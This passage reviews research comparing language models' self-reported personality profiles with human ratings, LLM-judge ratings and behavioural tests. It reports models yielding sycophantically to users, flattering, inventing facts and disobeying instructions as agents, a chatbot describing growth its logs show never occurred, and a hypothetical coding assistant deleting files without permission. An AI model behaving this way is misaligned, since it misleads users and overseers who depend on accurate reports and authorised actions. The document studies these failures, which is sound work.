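To get outside ratings, Contreras collected 2,500 answers from the same models, with each model answering each of 20 prompts five times. Four prompts were aimed at each trait. Three LLM judges rated all the answers. People also rated 300 of them, with 151 participants rating six answers each after practising on two examples with feedback. On average, people rated 12 answers per model and gave each model about 36 ratings.

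People and judges rated each answer on one statement per trait. The table lists what each statement asked about.

| Trait | Questionnaire items | What raters judged |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Whether the answer fitted the user's situation |
| Deference | 26 | Whether the model left the judgement to the user |
| Caution (Contreras calls it guardedness) | 16 | Whether the model held back from engaging fully |
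| Boldness | 10 | Whether the approach was original |
| Verbosity | 19 | Whether the answer contained more than the user asked for |

Each statement also had an opposite version, and raters saw one of the two at random, to cancel out any tendency to agree. But a single statement is much narrower than a scale of 10 to 29 items and is worded differently, so the study can compare rankings but not score levels.

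### Results for the five traits

The next table shows the correlations across the 25 models. The middle column corrects the first for random error.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Corrected for unreliability | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .26 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | −.18 | .25 |
| Caution | −.14 | −.18 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .14 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .71 | .53 |
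| Average | .09 | .15 | .51 |

People and judges ranked the models in broadly similar order on every trait except deference. The models' self-reports correlated only weakly with either group's ratings, averaging .09 for people and .13 for judges. No individual correlation between self-reports and people's ratings differed significantly from zero, and each interval extends about .35 to .45 on either side of the estimate.

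The mismatch between self-descriptions and outside ratings is most informative for caution, because unreliable ratings cannot explain it. People's average ratings of the models had a reliability of .62 for caution, the highest of the five traits. At that reliability, a perfect questionnaire could correlate with the ratings at up to about √.62, or .78. The observed correlation was −.14. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of −.51 to .27, so even the upper limit is far below .78.

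The result is less damning for the four prompts that Contreras wrote to call for caution. On those, the correlation was .35, and it was positive for each prompt. This estimate is uncertain, with an interval from −.05 to .62, and Contreras treats it only as a hypothesis. But it makes sense that caution shows mainly on prompts like these, since a cautious model and a careless one can write the same birthday poem.

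The questionnaire may also have measured something different from what the raters judged. Only six of the 16 caution items are about refusing requests or treating them as risky. Others are about keeping an impersonal tone, relying on standard sources or leaving out words such as "however". A model that writes drily but helps with nearly everything could therefore rate itself as cautious on many items, while people who read its answers would see no sign that it held back. The result shows that this scale is a poor guide to how much a model holds back, but not that models are wrong about how often they refuse.

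Verbosity is the partial exception, with a correlation of .40 between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings. The ratings were less reliable for this trait, which limited the possible correlation to .56, so the observed value is 71% of the maximum. The correlation stayed between .20 and .47 when Contreras left out each developer's models in turn. When each prompt was analyzed separately, the correlation was positive for 13 of the 20 prompts and averaged .22, significantly above zero. This fits the pattern in people, whose self-descriptions agree best with outside ratings on visible, neutral traits.

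Self-rated verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (a correlation of .12). People's ratings of verbosity correlated .44 with word count, and the judges' ratings .87. The judges seem to have treated verbosity almost as a synonym for length, whereas people also considered other things. The questionnaire items are about disclaimers, background information and related topics, so a model can score high on them without writing very long answers. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to confirm a true correlation of .40.

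### Why responsiveness looked like a special case

Self-rated responsiveness correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings, although the judges' and people's ratings correlated .59. If all three scores reflect the same trait, the correlation between self-ratings and people's ratings should be higher, because both correlate fairly well with the judges' ratings.

A short derivation shows how much. Suppose that one trait is the only thing the three scores have in common. Let s, p and j be the correlations of that trait with the self-reports, people's ratings and judges' ratings, and assume that none of them is negative. Then:

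- self-report and people correlate s × p
- self-report and judges correlate s × j
- people and judges correlate p × j

Multiplying the last two correlations gives s × p × j², which cannot exceed s × p because j² cannot exceed 1. The correlation between self-reports and people's ratings must therefore be at least as high as the product of the other two.

For responsiveness, the product is .53 × .59, or about .31 (Contreras gives .32, from unrounded figures), which is higher than the observed .18. If a single trait accounted for these numbers, j² would be .31 / .18, or about 1.7, meaning that the trait explained an impossible 170% of the variance in the judges' ratings. In a large sample, random errors by the human raters could not cause this discrepancy, because they reduce p, which lowers the product and the observed value by the same proportion.

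The rule applies to true correlations, and 25 models give only rough estimates of those. The estimated shortfall is .14, with a 95% interval from a shortfall of .36 to a surplus of .07, so a single trait remains possible. If the true shortfall were .14, the judges and the self-reports would have to share something besides the trait that people see. By a rough calculation from the width of the interval, a study would need about 120 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a shortfall of that size.

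Comparing the two correlations directly gives slightly stronger evidence. The difference between .53 and .18 is just significant (p = .042), but it would not be after correcting for testing five traits.

Contreras also tested whether the .53 could be explained by a liking for surface features, such as long answers, headings and exclamation marks, shared by the judges and the models they rate. Controlling for these features raised the figure to .67, when this explanation predicted a drop. Contreras now suggests that training gives the judges and the models a common idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. This explanation is plausible but has not been tested.

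Whatever the cause, checking a questionnaire only against LLM judges is risky. A developer who did this for self-rated responsiveness would find a correlation of .53 and might call the questionnaire valid, even though the correlation with human ratings is .18.

### How the revision changed the claims

The June version made stronger claims. It reported an average correlation of −.01 between models' self-reports and people's ratings, and a correlation of .04 for responsiveness. It called the responsiveness figures "mathematically incompatible" with a single trait and attributed the difference to the surface features that were later found not to explain it. It also reported a correlation of −.39 for boldness and concluded that models that describe themselves as original tend to seem less original to people.

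Contreras had mistakenly averaged the answers on each scale without first reversing the items where agreement indicates less of the trait, including 11 of the 29 responsiveness items. For caution, the wrong scores correlated −.42 with the correct ones, so a model with a high score often should have had a low one. After the correction, boldness correlated .10 with people's ratings and responsiveness .18. The June version also listed 16 items for boldness and 10 for caution, while the revision swaps those numbers, so the two boldness figures may not describe the same scale.

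The revision is also more cautious about a result that the June version called its clearest for any single trait. On the four prompts aimed at responsiveness, models that rated themselves as more responsive received lower ratings from people, and the corrected correlation is still −.42. But when Contreras split people's ratings for those prompts into halves, the two halves correlated about zero across models, so the ratings contained no reliable differences between models to compare with the self-reports.

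Even after the correction, the main conclusion is that self-reports are a poor guide to how people see the models, with verbosity the only likely exception. But the revised scoring key reveals another problem that affects how to interpret this conclusion. Agreeing with any item lowers the score on the responsiveness and deference scales and raises it on the caution and boldness scales. A model that answered 4 to every item would score 2 for responsiveness and deference and 4 for caution and boldness.

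Some of these items also contradict each other. A model scores higher on responsiveness for denying that it follows instructions exactly, and also for denying that it treats them as a starting point. It scores higher on boldness for claiming to state things plainly without qualification, and also for claiming to add reminders that individual situations differ.

Contreras reverse-keyed about half of the statements, so if models differed mainly in the intended traits, agreement should count in favour of a trait on some items and against it on others. Scales on which agreement always counts the same way would be expected if models differ mainly in how readily they agree, as Meyer and colleagues found for 56 other models. Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may have inflated the alphas, but reports that the average gap between forward and reverse items was no more than 0.22 points.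 This is only partly reassuring, because the average gap can be small even when some models lean towards "agree" and others towards "disagree".

If this agreement bias accounts for much of the variation in the scores, it could explain both the high alphas and the weak correlations with people's ratings. The .09 would then show that the questionnaire is flawed, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether models describe themselves accurately. Contreras has published the data, so other researchers can test this by estimating each model's bias and removing it from the scores before comparing them with people's ratings.

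### Texts that readers also rated favourably

Sophie Körner and colleagues at the University of Mainz compared models' self-ratings with people's in a November 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*. According to Nautilus, 70 people and seven models (two versions of ChatGPT, Llama 3, Gemma, Gemini, Phi-3 and Orca-2) filled in questionnaires on the Big Five, self-esteem and narcissism. On average, the models described themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people did.

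The models and the human participants also wrote short self-descriptions in German. According to the Asharq Al-Awsat article *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟*, the questions covered how the writers saw themselves, how they thought others saw them, their hopes for the future and their behaviour under stress. Each model wrote ten texts, for a total of 70, and people wrote another 70. Ten people and six chatbots then rated the writer of each text on the same traits and guessed whether the writer was a human or a machine.

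Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Chatbots halten sich für besonders stabil*, a German radio station's summary, reports that human readers also rated the chatbots more favourably than they rated the human authors on all five traits, most of all on emotional stability. The level of the models' self-ratings differed from that of human authors in the same direction, which complicates the idea that only the models' self-ratings are favourable.

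The raters of the Mainz texts mostly read more self-description. If a model writes that it stays calm in a crisis, a reader who rates it as calm is largely taking its word for it. Contreras's raters instead read answers to ordinary requests, which give a model less opportunity to praise itself. The Mainz texts did show some behaviour, since a reader can see whether the writing is orderly or polite. But orderly, polite writing makes a model seem conscientious and agreeable however it behaves elsewhere.

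Human readers correctly guessed whether a person or a machine had written the text in 83% of cases, and chatbot readers did so in 67%. The human readers noticed that the machine texts were longer, stiffer and more technical. Some of the high ratings for emotional stability may therefore reflect what readers expect of a machine. Researchers could test this by matching the texts for length and style and telling randomly chosen readers that a human wrote them.

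Comparing models with people also doesn't show whether a model overrates itself. Suppose a chatbot rates its agreeableness at 4.6 and readers rate it at 4.5, while human authors rate themselves at 3.8 and readers give them 3.7. The chatbot scores higher than the humans on both measures, but it overrates itself by the same 0.1 points as they do. To measure overrating, a researcher has to subtract each model's outside rating from its self-rating. The result can be negative, as it was for Huang and Hadfi's agents, which rated their own agreeableness lower than their observers did.

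The Mainz study is too small to show much about whether questionnaires and outside ratings rank the models in the same order, because with seven models a correlation has to reach about .75 to be significant. For the human writers, questionnaire scores correlated .28 on average with ratings by people and .33 with ratings by chatbots. Both groups of raters did better than chance on every trait except narcissism. A correlation of .28 means that the two sets of scores share only about 8% of their variance, so even people's character is hard to judge from a short self-description. Models are probably no easier to rank this way, particularly as Asharq Al-Awsat reports that they differed more clearly in their questionnaires than in the ratings of their texts.

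The chatbots were also more generous raters than the people, generally giving higher ratings for openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and self-esteem, and lower ones for narcissism. *Ce personalitate cred că au chatboții AI?*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, mentions the same tendency for openness and self-esteem when chatbots rated human authors. If a researcher replaces human readers with LLM judges, models may therefore appear to overrate themselves less, only because the judges are more generous.

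### Does training change the description or the conduct?

Contreras thinks the gap comes mainly from training, which may change how a model describes itself without changing how it behaves. Developers reward answers that sound helpful and confident, and this training can also shape a model's answers to a questionnaire.

There is good evidence that training affects self-descriptions. Zierahn and colleagues, for example, found signs that instruction tuning moves questionnaire scores towards admired traits. But this alone does not explain why self-descriptions and outside ratings differ, because if training also makes the model's conduct more agreeable, the new self-description is accurate.

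Another of Contreras's results counts against a simple version of this explanation. The questionnaire measured each kind of behaviour with both direct statements and scenarios in which the model chose one of four responses, and the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated. If training had given each model a single, coherent self-image, that image should have affected its answers in both formats. Contreras allows that the survey format might bring out a separate "survey-taking" persona. The agreement bias described above could also make the rankings differ, because it influences answers to statements but not choices between four responses in random order.

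A better test would follow one model through post-training. Researchers would give several saved versions of it the same questionnaire, and have people rate each version's answers to the same prompts without knowing which version wrote them. If self-rated caution rose from version to version and outside ratings of caution stayed the same, training would have changed only the model's self-description. Developers have the saved versions needed for this test, and outside researchers have them for some open models.

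### Can a model know its own tendencies?

A model may also describe itself inaccurately because it has no record of its other conversations. Training may have given it some usable knowledge of its habits, but it can write a fluent self-description without that knowledge.

Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, give an unusually clear example because they could compare a system's claims with its logs. They built Lita, a companion chatbot that started conversations on Slack, and nine of their colleagues used it for about a month. Lita was meant to build up a memory of each user and a first-person account of its own changes. The users then rated seven statements that the researchers had drawn from that account with the help of another model.

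The four statements about Lita's style averaged 72% agreement, and the three about its relations with people averaged 22%. Only one of the nine users agreed that Lita felt itself changing and growing through their conversations. Lita kept describing its own growth, but the logs showed that the users were right to doubt it. Lita was supposed to strengthen an observation about itself whenever a similar one came up. The program compared observations by splitting them into words at the spaces, but the entries were in Japanese, which does not put spaces between words, so the strengthening step never ran.

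The users were not always so well informed. The same fault affected Lita's record of their habits and interests, which discarded 73.6% of its observations, yet on average users rated Lita's understanding of their interests at the middle of the scale. Ikeda and Ishikawa argue that users can check claims about behaviour they see or about their own feelings, but not claims about processes inside the system.

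Nine colleagues of the developers are a small and unusual group, and Lita's self-description came partly from a faulty memory that most assistants do not have. Still, the case shows that a model can describe a change in itself when the process that should have caused it never happened. It also fits Contreras's result for verbosity, a trait that readers can observe directly in the text.

Researchers could test this explanation by showing a model a few dozen of its own answers, without saying who wrote them, and having it rate the author on the same items it had answered about itself. If these ratings agreed with people's ratings and the questionnaire answers did not, lack of evidence would be the likely cause. If the model still rated the author far more favourably than people did, the problem would be in how it judges the answers.

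### Do the raters see enough?

Unreliable outside ratings could explain some of the difference. Human raters in Contreras's study often disagreed about individual answers. Averaging made the ratings of whole models more reliable, but their reliability was still only .31 to .62, depending on the trait. Random error could hide a fairly strong relationship, and it may have done so for verbosity, where correcting for it raises the correlation from .40 to .71. For the other four traits, the corrected correlations remain between −.18 and .26. Excluding raters who rushed also made no real difference.

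Correcting for random error does not help if the prompts give a one-sided picture. People and judges rated answers to the same 20 prompts. If a model was reserved on those prompts but open on most others, both groups would agree that it was cautious and be wrong about the model in general. The .63 agreement between people and judges on caution shows that the models' answers differed in this sample, but not that they would differ in the same way on other prompts. Contreras acknowledges that there may have been too few prompts to bring out the behaviour.

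A researcher can check whether there are enough prompts by splitting them randomly into two halves and correlating the models' average ratings between the halves. A low correlation would mean that the outside ratings depend too much on the choice of prompts to serve as a standard for the self-reports.

### Perhaps there is little to agree about

Self-reports and outside ratings can rank models in the same order only if the models differ in a lasting way, and some evidence suggests that they differ little. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in the Big Five scores that Zierahn and colleagues collected. *Implicit Perception of Differences between NLP‐Produced and Human‐Produced Language* describes a test in which 20 raters judged eight conversations with Meena, an older Google chatbot, and eight with different people. Ratings of agreeableness varied more for Meena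 than for the eight people.

Meena predates the post-training that gives current assistants a steady manner, so its changeable character is weak evidence about them. The 3% comes from questionnaires, and models may differ more in what they do than in how they answer Big Five items. Contreras's ratings give some support to this, because people and judges agreed at .53 or more on four of the five traits, which they could not have done if the models had all behaved alike.

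For those four traits, then, a complete lack of differences between the models is the least likely explanation, at least for the 20 prompts. But for deference, agreement between people and judges was only .25, an estimate too uncertain to rule out zero, and the three judges also agreed with each other least on this trait. Either the models hardly differ in deference, or the raters do not mean the same thing by it. In both cases, the −.10 correlation between self-reported deference and people's ratings is almost no evidence of whether the models described themselves accurately.

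## Checking a profile against what the model does

Suppose a coding assistant rates itself as careful, and people who have read its answers agree. A company gives it access to a shared drive, and it deletes a folder without asking. Although the self-report and the outside ratings agreed, they didn't help the company predict this. Buyers and regulators use a profile to predict how a model will behave, so the last test of a profile is to compare it with the model's actual behavior.

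Researchers have done this with three kinds of measure.

| Measure | What the researcher records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural task | What the model does when it has a decision to make, such as how many cards it turns over in a game | Whether it acts the same way outside the game |
| Situational judgement test | Which action the model picks or recommends in a described scene | Whether it would take that action itself |
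| Generation probability | How likely the model is to write an answer that expresses the trait | What it does when no prepared answer fits |

A behavioural task can be simple. Contreras checked self-rated verbosity by counting words, which measures what a model does without relying on anyone's opinion.

### Five measures of behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models filled in the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. They also did four tasks adapted from psychology:

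- **Risk-taking.** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards bring rewards and bad ones bring penalties. The answer is a number, so a preference for option "A" or "B" cannot distort it.
- **Stereotyping.** The model matches the names of two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions, half of them altered to include invented names, and states its confidence. It later reviews each answer and states its confidence again. One score compares confidence with accuracy, and another compares the two confidence ratings.
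- **Sycophancy.** The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. The score is how often it changes its answer to match.

The researchers ran every test on each model 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. For each model and task, they estimated whether a higher score on a trait went with more or less of the behaviour the task measured. They then checked whether the direction matched research on people, which links agreeableness to more conformity and self-regulation to less risk-taking.

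Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction in 43% to 50% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 64%, GPT-4o in 68% and Qwen3-235B in 82%. Only Qwen3-235B's result differed significantly from chance. With 12 models, the probability that at least one would differ significantly by luck is about 46%, if the tests are independent.

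The researchers also prompted the models to be agreeable. This sharply raised self-rated agreeableness, but sycophancy changed little, and the change wasn't consistent across three versions of the prompt. Prompting for self-regulation also raised the self-ratings but had no reliable effect on how the models played the card game.

Han and colleagues conclude that training and prompts shape what models say about themselves more than what they do. The persona experiment supports this well, at least for two traits and two tasks. The comparison with people is harder to interpret, because it counts a link between questionnaire answers and behaviour as a failure if the link runs against the human pattern. If agreeable models reliably resisted users' opinions, for example, the questionnaire would predict behaviour but the result would still count as a failure.

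The links also come from comparing runs of the same model, so a buyer cannot use them to rank different models. The same limit applies to correlations across one model's personas. The honesty scores also measure only part of honesty, because a model can judge its own accuracy well and still hide a mistake from a user.

### Asking about one specific behaviour

The same team, with one new member, then examined whether the Big Five was the wrong questionnaire to use. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) used the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that the best predictor of an act is the intention to perform that particular act. In the theory, this intention depends on the person's attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have.

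Questions based on this theory specify the action and its setting. For example, they ask whether respondents intend to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, whereas a Big Five item might ask whether they are cautious in general. In people, stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47.

The study used 11 models and versions of the same four tasks. Each task had two opposing policies, which for sycophancy were to rely on independent judgement and to defer when uncertain. A model rated statements about one of the policies and then did the task in the same conversation. The researchers did not prompt it to be consistent. They scored how closely its behaviour matched the policy it had just rated, and correlated these scores with the ratings. Testing two policies under 27 combinations of settings gave about 54 pairs of scores per model.

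They then repeated the comparison with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The table shows the average correlation within a model, using the kind of specific question that predicted best on each task.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 |
| Stereotyping | −.59 | −.66 |

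When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of .40 with behaviour on honesty, sycophancy and the card game. This is within the usual range for correlations between people's intentions and their behaviour. The Big Five trait most strongly correlated with behaviour on each of these tasks reached only .06 or .07. Of 88 correlations between Big Five traits and behaviour, three were significant, about as many as chance would produce.

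But the comparison is biased towards the specific questions. Suppose a model never changes its answer under pressure, and rates independent judgement 5 and deferring 2. Its behaviour always matches the first policy and never the second, so its ratings and behaviour correlate perfectly. The same model may rate its agreeableness 3.8 in every run, and a score that never changes cannot correlate with anything. The Big Five would therefore show almost no correlation with behaviour here, even if more agreeable models did give in more often than others.

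Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and defend it on the grounds that being tied to a behaviour is the advantage they wanted to test. Their comparison between models is closer to what a buyer needs to know, and its results are mixed. Models that rated themselves as more neurotic turned over fewer cards, as theory predicts, but those that rated themselves as more open showed more stereotyping, contrary to theory. With 11 models, neither result is firm, and the data don't fully support the paper's remark that self-reports are useful for selecting models.

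The scoring could explain the negative correlation for stereotyping. If a model strongly endorses unbiased sorting but gives the same stereotyped answers whichever policy it has rated, its behaviour will match the policy it likes less, and the correlation will be negative. This explanation is simpler than Kocielnik and colleagues' comparison to people who try to suppress a bias and show more of it. When the researchers instead tested whether a change in a model's ratings went with a change in its bias, the correlation was slightly positive (.16).

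### A disposition, or following its own words

If a model answers on a questionnaire that it will hold its ground, and then does, it may have a stable disposition to do so. But if the questionnaire is in the same conversation, the model's earlier answer may also have influenced its behavior. Giving the questionnaire in a separate conversation removes that influence without changing any stable disposition.

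Answering a questionnaire first made some models much less sycophantic. After rating statements about independent judgement, the models almost never gave in to the user. Without the questionnaire, several of them, including Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, gave in roughly 75% to 100% of the time. An auditor who asked about sycophancy and then tested for it in the same conversation would report that these models resist pressure, even though they usually give in during ordinary use.

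The researchers also correlated the models' behaviour in one arrangement with their behaviour in the other. The correlation was .98 for stereotyping, .45 for honesty, .41 for the card game and −.02 for sycophancy. Self-reports of sycophancy were steadier than the behaviour, with a correlation of .59, so changes in the models' self-descriptions do not explain why the link between self-report and behaviour disappeared.

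Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (.66), still had a significant positive link in separate conversations. Qwen3-235B, the only model to beat chance in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14. Even for honesty, few models were close to the .53 correlation. Three had correlations of .86 to .97, and seven were at .15 or below.

Giving the models one of 30 personas made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but did not restore any lost link between a model's self-description and its behaviour. For honesty, the average correlation between the two fell from .53 to .38. A company that gives its assistant a custom character should therefore retest the assistant's behaviour, even if its self-descriptions have become more consistent.

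Separate conversations are right for predicting ordinary use, because users do not begin by giving the model a questionnaire. To find out why answers and behaviour are linked within one conversation, a researcher could plant answers that the model did not give, as Ward and colleagues did with other material. For example, the planted answer could be that the model usually defers to users. If this makes the model defer, it is following the text, but if it still does not defer, its behaviour has some other source.

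### Turning questionnaire statements into scenes

Self-reports may fail to predict behavior because the tasks are too different from the questionnaire. For example, turning over cards in a game bears little resemblance to the statement "I am careful". In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reduced this difference by building each test from a questionnaire statement.

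The researchers collected statements on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded 155 of them as general advice. For example, a statement about trying to see things from another person's side became advice that people should try to do so. A language model then wrote scenes in which a user has to choose whether to follow the advice or go against it. In one, a cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes, and the user has not checked their savings or work schedule.

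Three people reviewed each scene, and the researchers kept the 2,262 scenes that all three accepted. To check the reviewers, the researchers attached the wrong statements to 100 scenes. The reviewers rejected 87% of these, compared with 8% of the real ones. Ten people then chose the better action in each of the kept scenes.

The 25 models answered each scene 20 times in their own words and had to recommend one of the two actions. An LLM judge recorded which action each answer recommended. The judge didn't have to score the quality of the answers, so the biases of LLM judges matter less here. It agreed with the researchers on all 100 answers they checked.

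All ten people asked about the trip to Iceland advised waiting, while Grok 4 recommended booking it. In scenes where 80% to 90% of people agreed, even the strongest models recommended the other action about 15% to 20% of the time, and many small models matched the majority little more often than chance. The people came mostly from the United States and Britain, so their consensus is evidence of a social norm in those countries but doesn't prove which choice is right.

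To compare behaviour with self-reports, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenes on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. Scenes with more agreement would count unfairly against some self-reports, because a model that usually recommends considering other people's feelings may sensibly make an exception when the other person is plainly in the wrong. All 25 models put themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-reports also often failed to predict how the models' behaviour ranked on a trait, and including all the scenes weakened the relationship further.

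The mismatch in level is weaker evidence against the self-reports than it looks, because a 3 on a seven-point scale does not correspond to any particular percentage of impulsive choices, and that percentage depends on how large a downside the writer of a scene gives to waiting. The failure to predict the ranking does not have this problem, but it may have happened because the models behave too similarly to leave much for a questionnaire to predict, rather than because the self-reports are inaccurate. Even when people were divided, ten models from different families recommended the same action at least 83% of the time on average.

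Chance variation is a poor explanation, because even on the most divisive scenes a model's 20 answers favoured the same action more than 90% of the time.

Scenario tests can also draw fewer refusals. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which introduced TRAIT, found that eight mostly small models refused about half the items on human questionnaires but only about 3% of TRAIT's scenarios. However, both tests, like VirtueMap's ethical dilemmas, only record the model's answer about what should be done.

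### How likely is a trait-expressing answer?

With open models, a researcher can calculate how probable an answer is without waiting for the model to write it. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's words, each given the words before it. If an answer has three words with probabilities of .5, .2 and .1, the answer's probability is .01. Researchers normally use the logarithm of the probability, which replaces the product with a sum.

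Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) applied this to eight open models in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*. They used 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five prepared answers. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how closely the answers resembled their own thinking and filled in questionnaires on values and the Big Five. An answer counted as relevant to a trait if its ratings correlated with people's scores on that trait at .3 or more, in either direction. A model's score for the trait was the average log-probability it assigned to the relevant answers.

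The researchers then ranked the traits within each model from most to least pronounced. Rankings from two Big Five questionnaires had an average correlation of .77, and those from two values questionnaires had an average of .74. Questionnaire rankings correlated only .11 to .31 with rankings from generation probabilities. The two Big Five questionnaires would be expected to agree, however, because the shorter one is an abridgement of the longer. Rankings of only five traits are also unstable, and the correlations for single models ranged from −.80 to .90.

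Another comparison is how consistent the results are across items for the same trait. In Qwen2.5-72B, an item's trait accounted for 73% of the variation in the model's answers to a 44-item questionnaire. Sorting the 44 items into five groups at random would account for about 4/43, or 9%. The trait accounted for 4% of the variation in that model's generation probabilities and no more in any other model's, about the same as random sorting.

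Song and colleagues think questionnaire items reveal which trait they measure, so a model can recognise related items and answer them alike. Real queries give fewer such clues. On this view, a questionnaire profile is neatly structured because the model understands the questionnaire.

That is plausible, but the generation scores could also lack structure because they are a rough measure. A long answer is less probable than a short one regardless of the trait it expresses, and the paper's formula has no term for length. As written, the formula also doesn't distinguish between answers that extraverts endorse and answers they reject. A better measure would compare two answers of similar length to the same query, one that admits a mistake and one that conceals it. If their natural log-probabilities are −40 and −42, the model is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to write the honest one. This comparison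 would largely cancel out the model's tendency to favor certain topics or lengths.

### Claimed traits and known failures

Developers also describe the character they want their models to have, so researchers can compare a profile with that description. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposites, such as obedient and rebellious. They placed the results on six dimensions derived from people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. Commercial models were closest to characters such as Data, the android in *Star Trek*, while the profiles of open models were weaker and more contradictory.

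Two annotators then looked for the same traits in the developers' public documents. Competence, knowledge and obedience came up most often across developers, while Anthropic's documents put kindness and honesty first. The researchers found that known failures conflicted with each kind of claim. Models that call themselves precise invent facts, those that call themselves kind flatter users, and those that call themselves obedient disobey instructions when they work as agents.

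These conflicts are a good reason not to take a model's self-description at face value, but the description may still be informative, since even a precise person makes mistakes. Finding out requires measuring every model's error rate on the same test, then checking whether models that claim more precision invent facts less often.

Agreement with a developer's documents is also weak evidence, since a developer may train a model on the text that describes its intended character. Some of the coding is doubtful too. The annotators counted DeepSeek's commitment to publishing its models as a sign that the models are "transparent" rather than "machiavellian", but a company can publish a manipulative model.

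### A fair test needs many situations

Defenders of questionnaires can reply that people's traits are also a weak guide to what they do on a single task. Kocielnik and colleagues cite research in which broad human traits rarely correlate above .20 with a specific behaviour. A careful person may still leave home without an umbrella because of the weather forecast, a late night or a ringing phone. Over a hundred mornings, these influences largely cancel out and the person's carefulness becomes easier to see.

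Models' answers depend on the situation too. TRAIT contains five scenes for each description of a behaviour, such as preferring sociable hobbies. Lee and colleagues found that models often chose the high-trait answer in two or three of the five, and rarely in all or none. A researcher who used only one scene could have called the same model sociable or solitary, depending on which scene it was.

A short formula gives the benefit of averaging. Let r be the correlation between a questionnaire score and behaviour in one situation, and let c be the average correlation between behaviour in two different situations. If the situations are otherwise alike, the questionnaire's correlation with average behaviour over n situations is

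r × √n / √(1 + (n − 1) × c)

The table uses r = .20 and c = .10. The last column gives the number of independent models a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the 5% level.

| Situations | Correlation with average behaviour | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | 194 |
| 5 | .38 | 53 |
| 20 | .53 | 26 |
| 100 | .61 | 19 |

A study that tests 25 models in only one situation would probably miss a link between profile and behaviour as strong as those found in people. It would have a reasonable chance of finding the link if it used 20 situations. The situations have to differ, because running the same card game 20 times only measures behaviour in that game more precisely.

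Averaging over more situations strengthens a weak correlation, but a correlation of zero stays zero however many situations the researcher adds. The results of Taubenfeld and colleagues are therefore harder to explain away than those from single tasks. They had an average of more than 500 scenes per trait before setting aside those with a clear consensus, and self-reports still predicted the models' ranking poorly.

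The weakness of broad traits also doesn't fully explain the near-chance result that Han and colleagues reported. If a trait and a behaviour truly correlate at .20, a researcher with 27 pairs of scores will find a significant link only about 17% of the time, but about 99% of the significant links will run in the right direction. In the study, only roughly half of the significant links did. The best defence against this result is that human traits describe differences between people, and there is little reason to expect the same links between runs of one model at different temperatures.

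A question should be about as broad as the behavior it is meant to predict. To predict whether a coding assistant will check with the user before deleting files, a researcher should ask it about deleting files. To test a general caution score, the researcher should compare it with how cautiously the model behaves on average across many kinds of work, such as coding, medical questions and financial advice.

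For the coding assistant, the researcher could write 40 tasks in which deleting a file would be convenient but nobody has authorised it. In a separate conversation, the model estimates how often it would ask first. If it estimates 95% but asks in 24 of the 40 tasks, or 60%, the two figures are on the same scale, so the 35-point difference measures how far the model overrates itself. Repeating this with other models shows whether those with higher estimates also ask more often, even if they overrate themselves.

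Some behavior is too rare to show up in an average. If a model never deletes a file without asking in 300 independent tasks, the true rate at which it does so could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks). At that rate, an assistant that does 10,000 such tasks a month would delete files without permission about 100 times a month.
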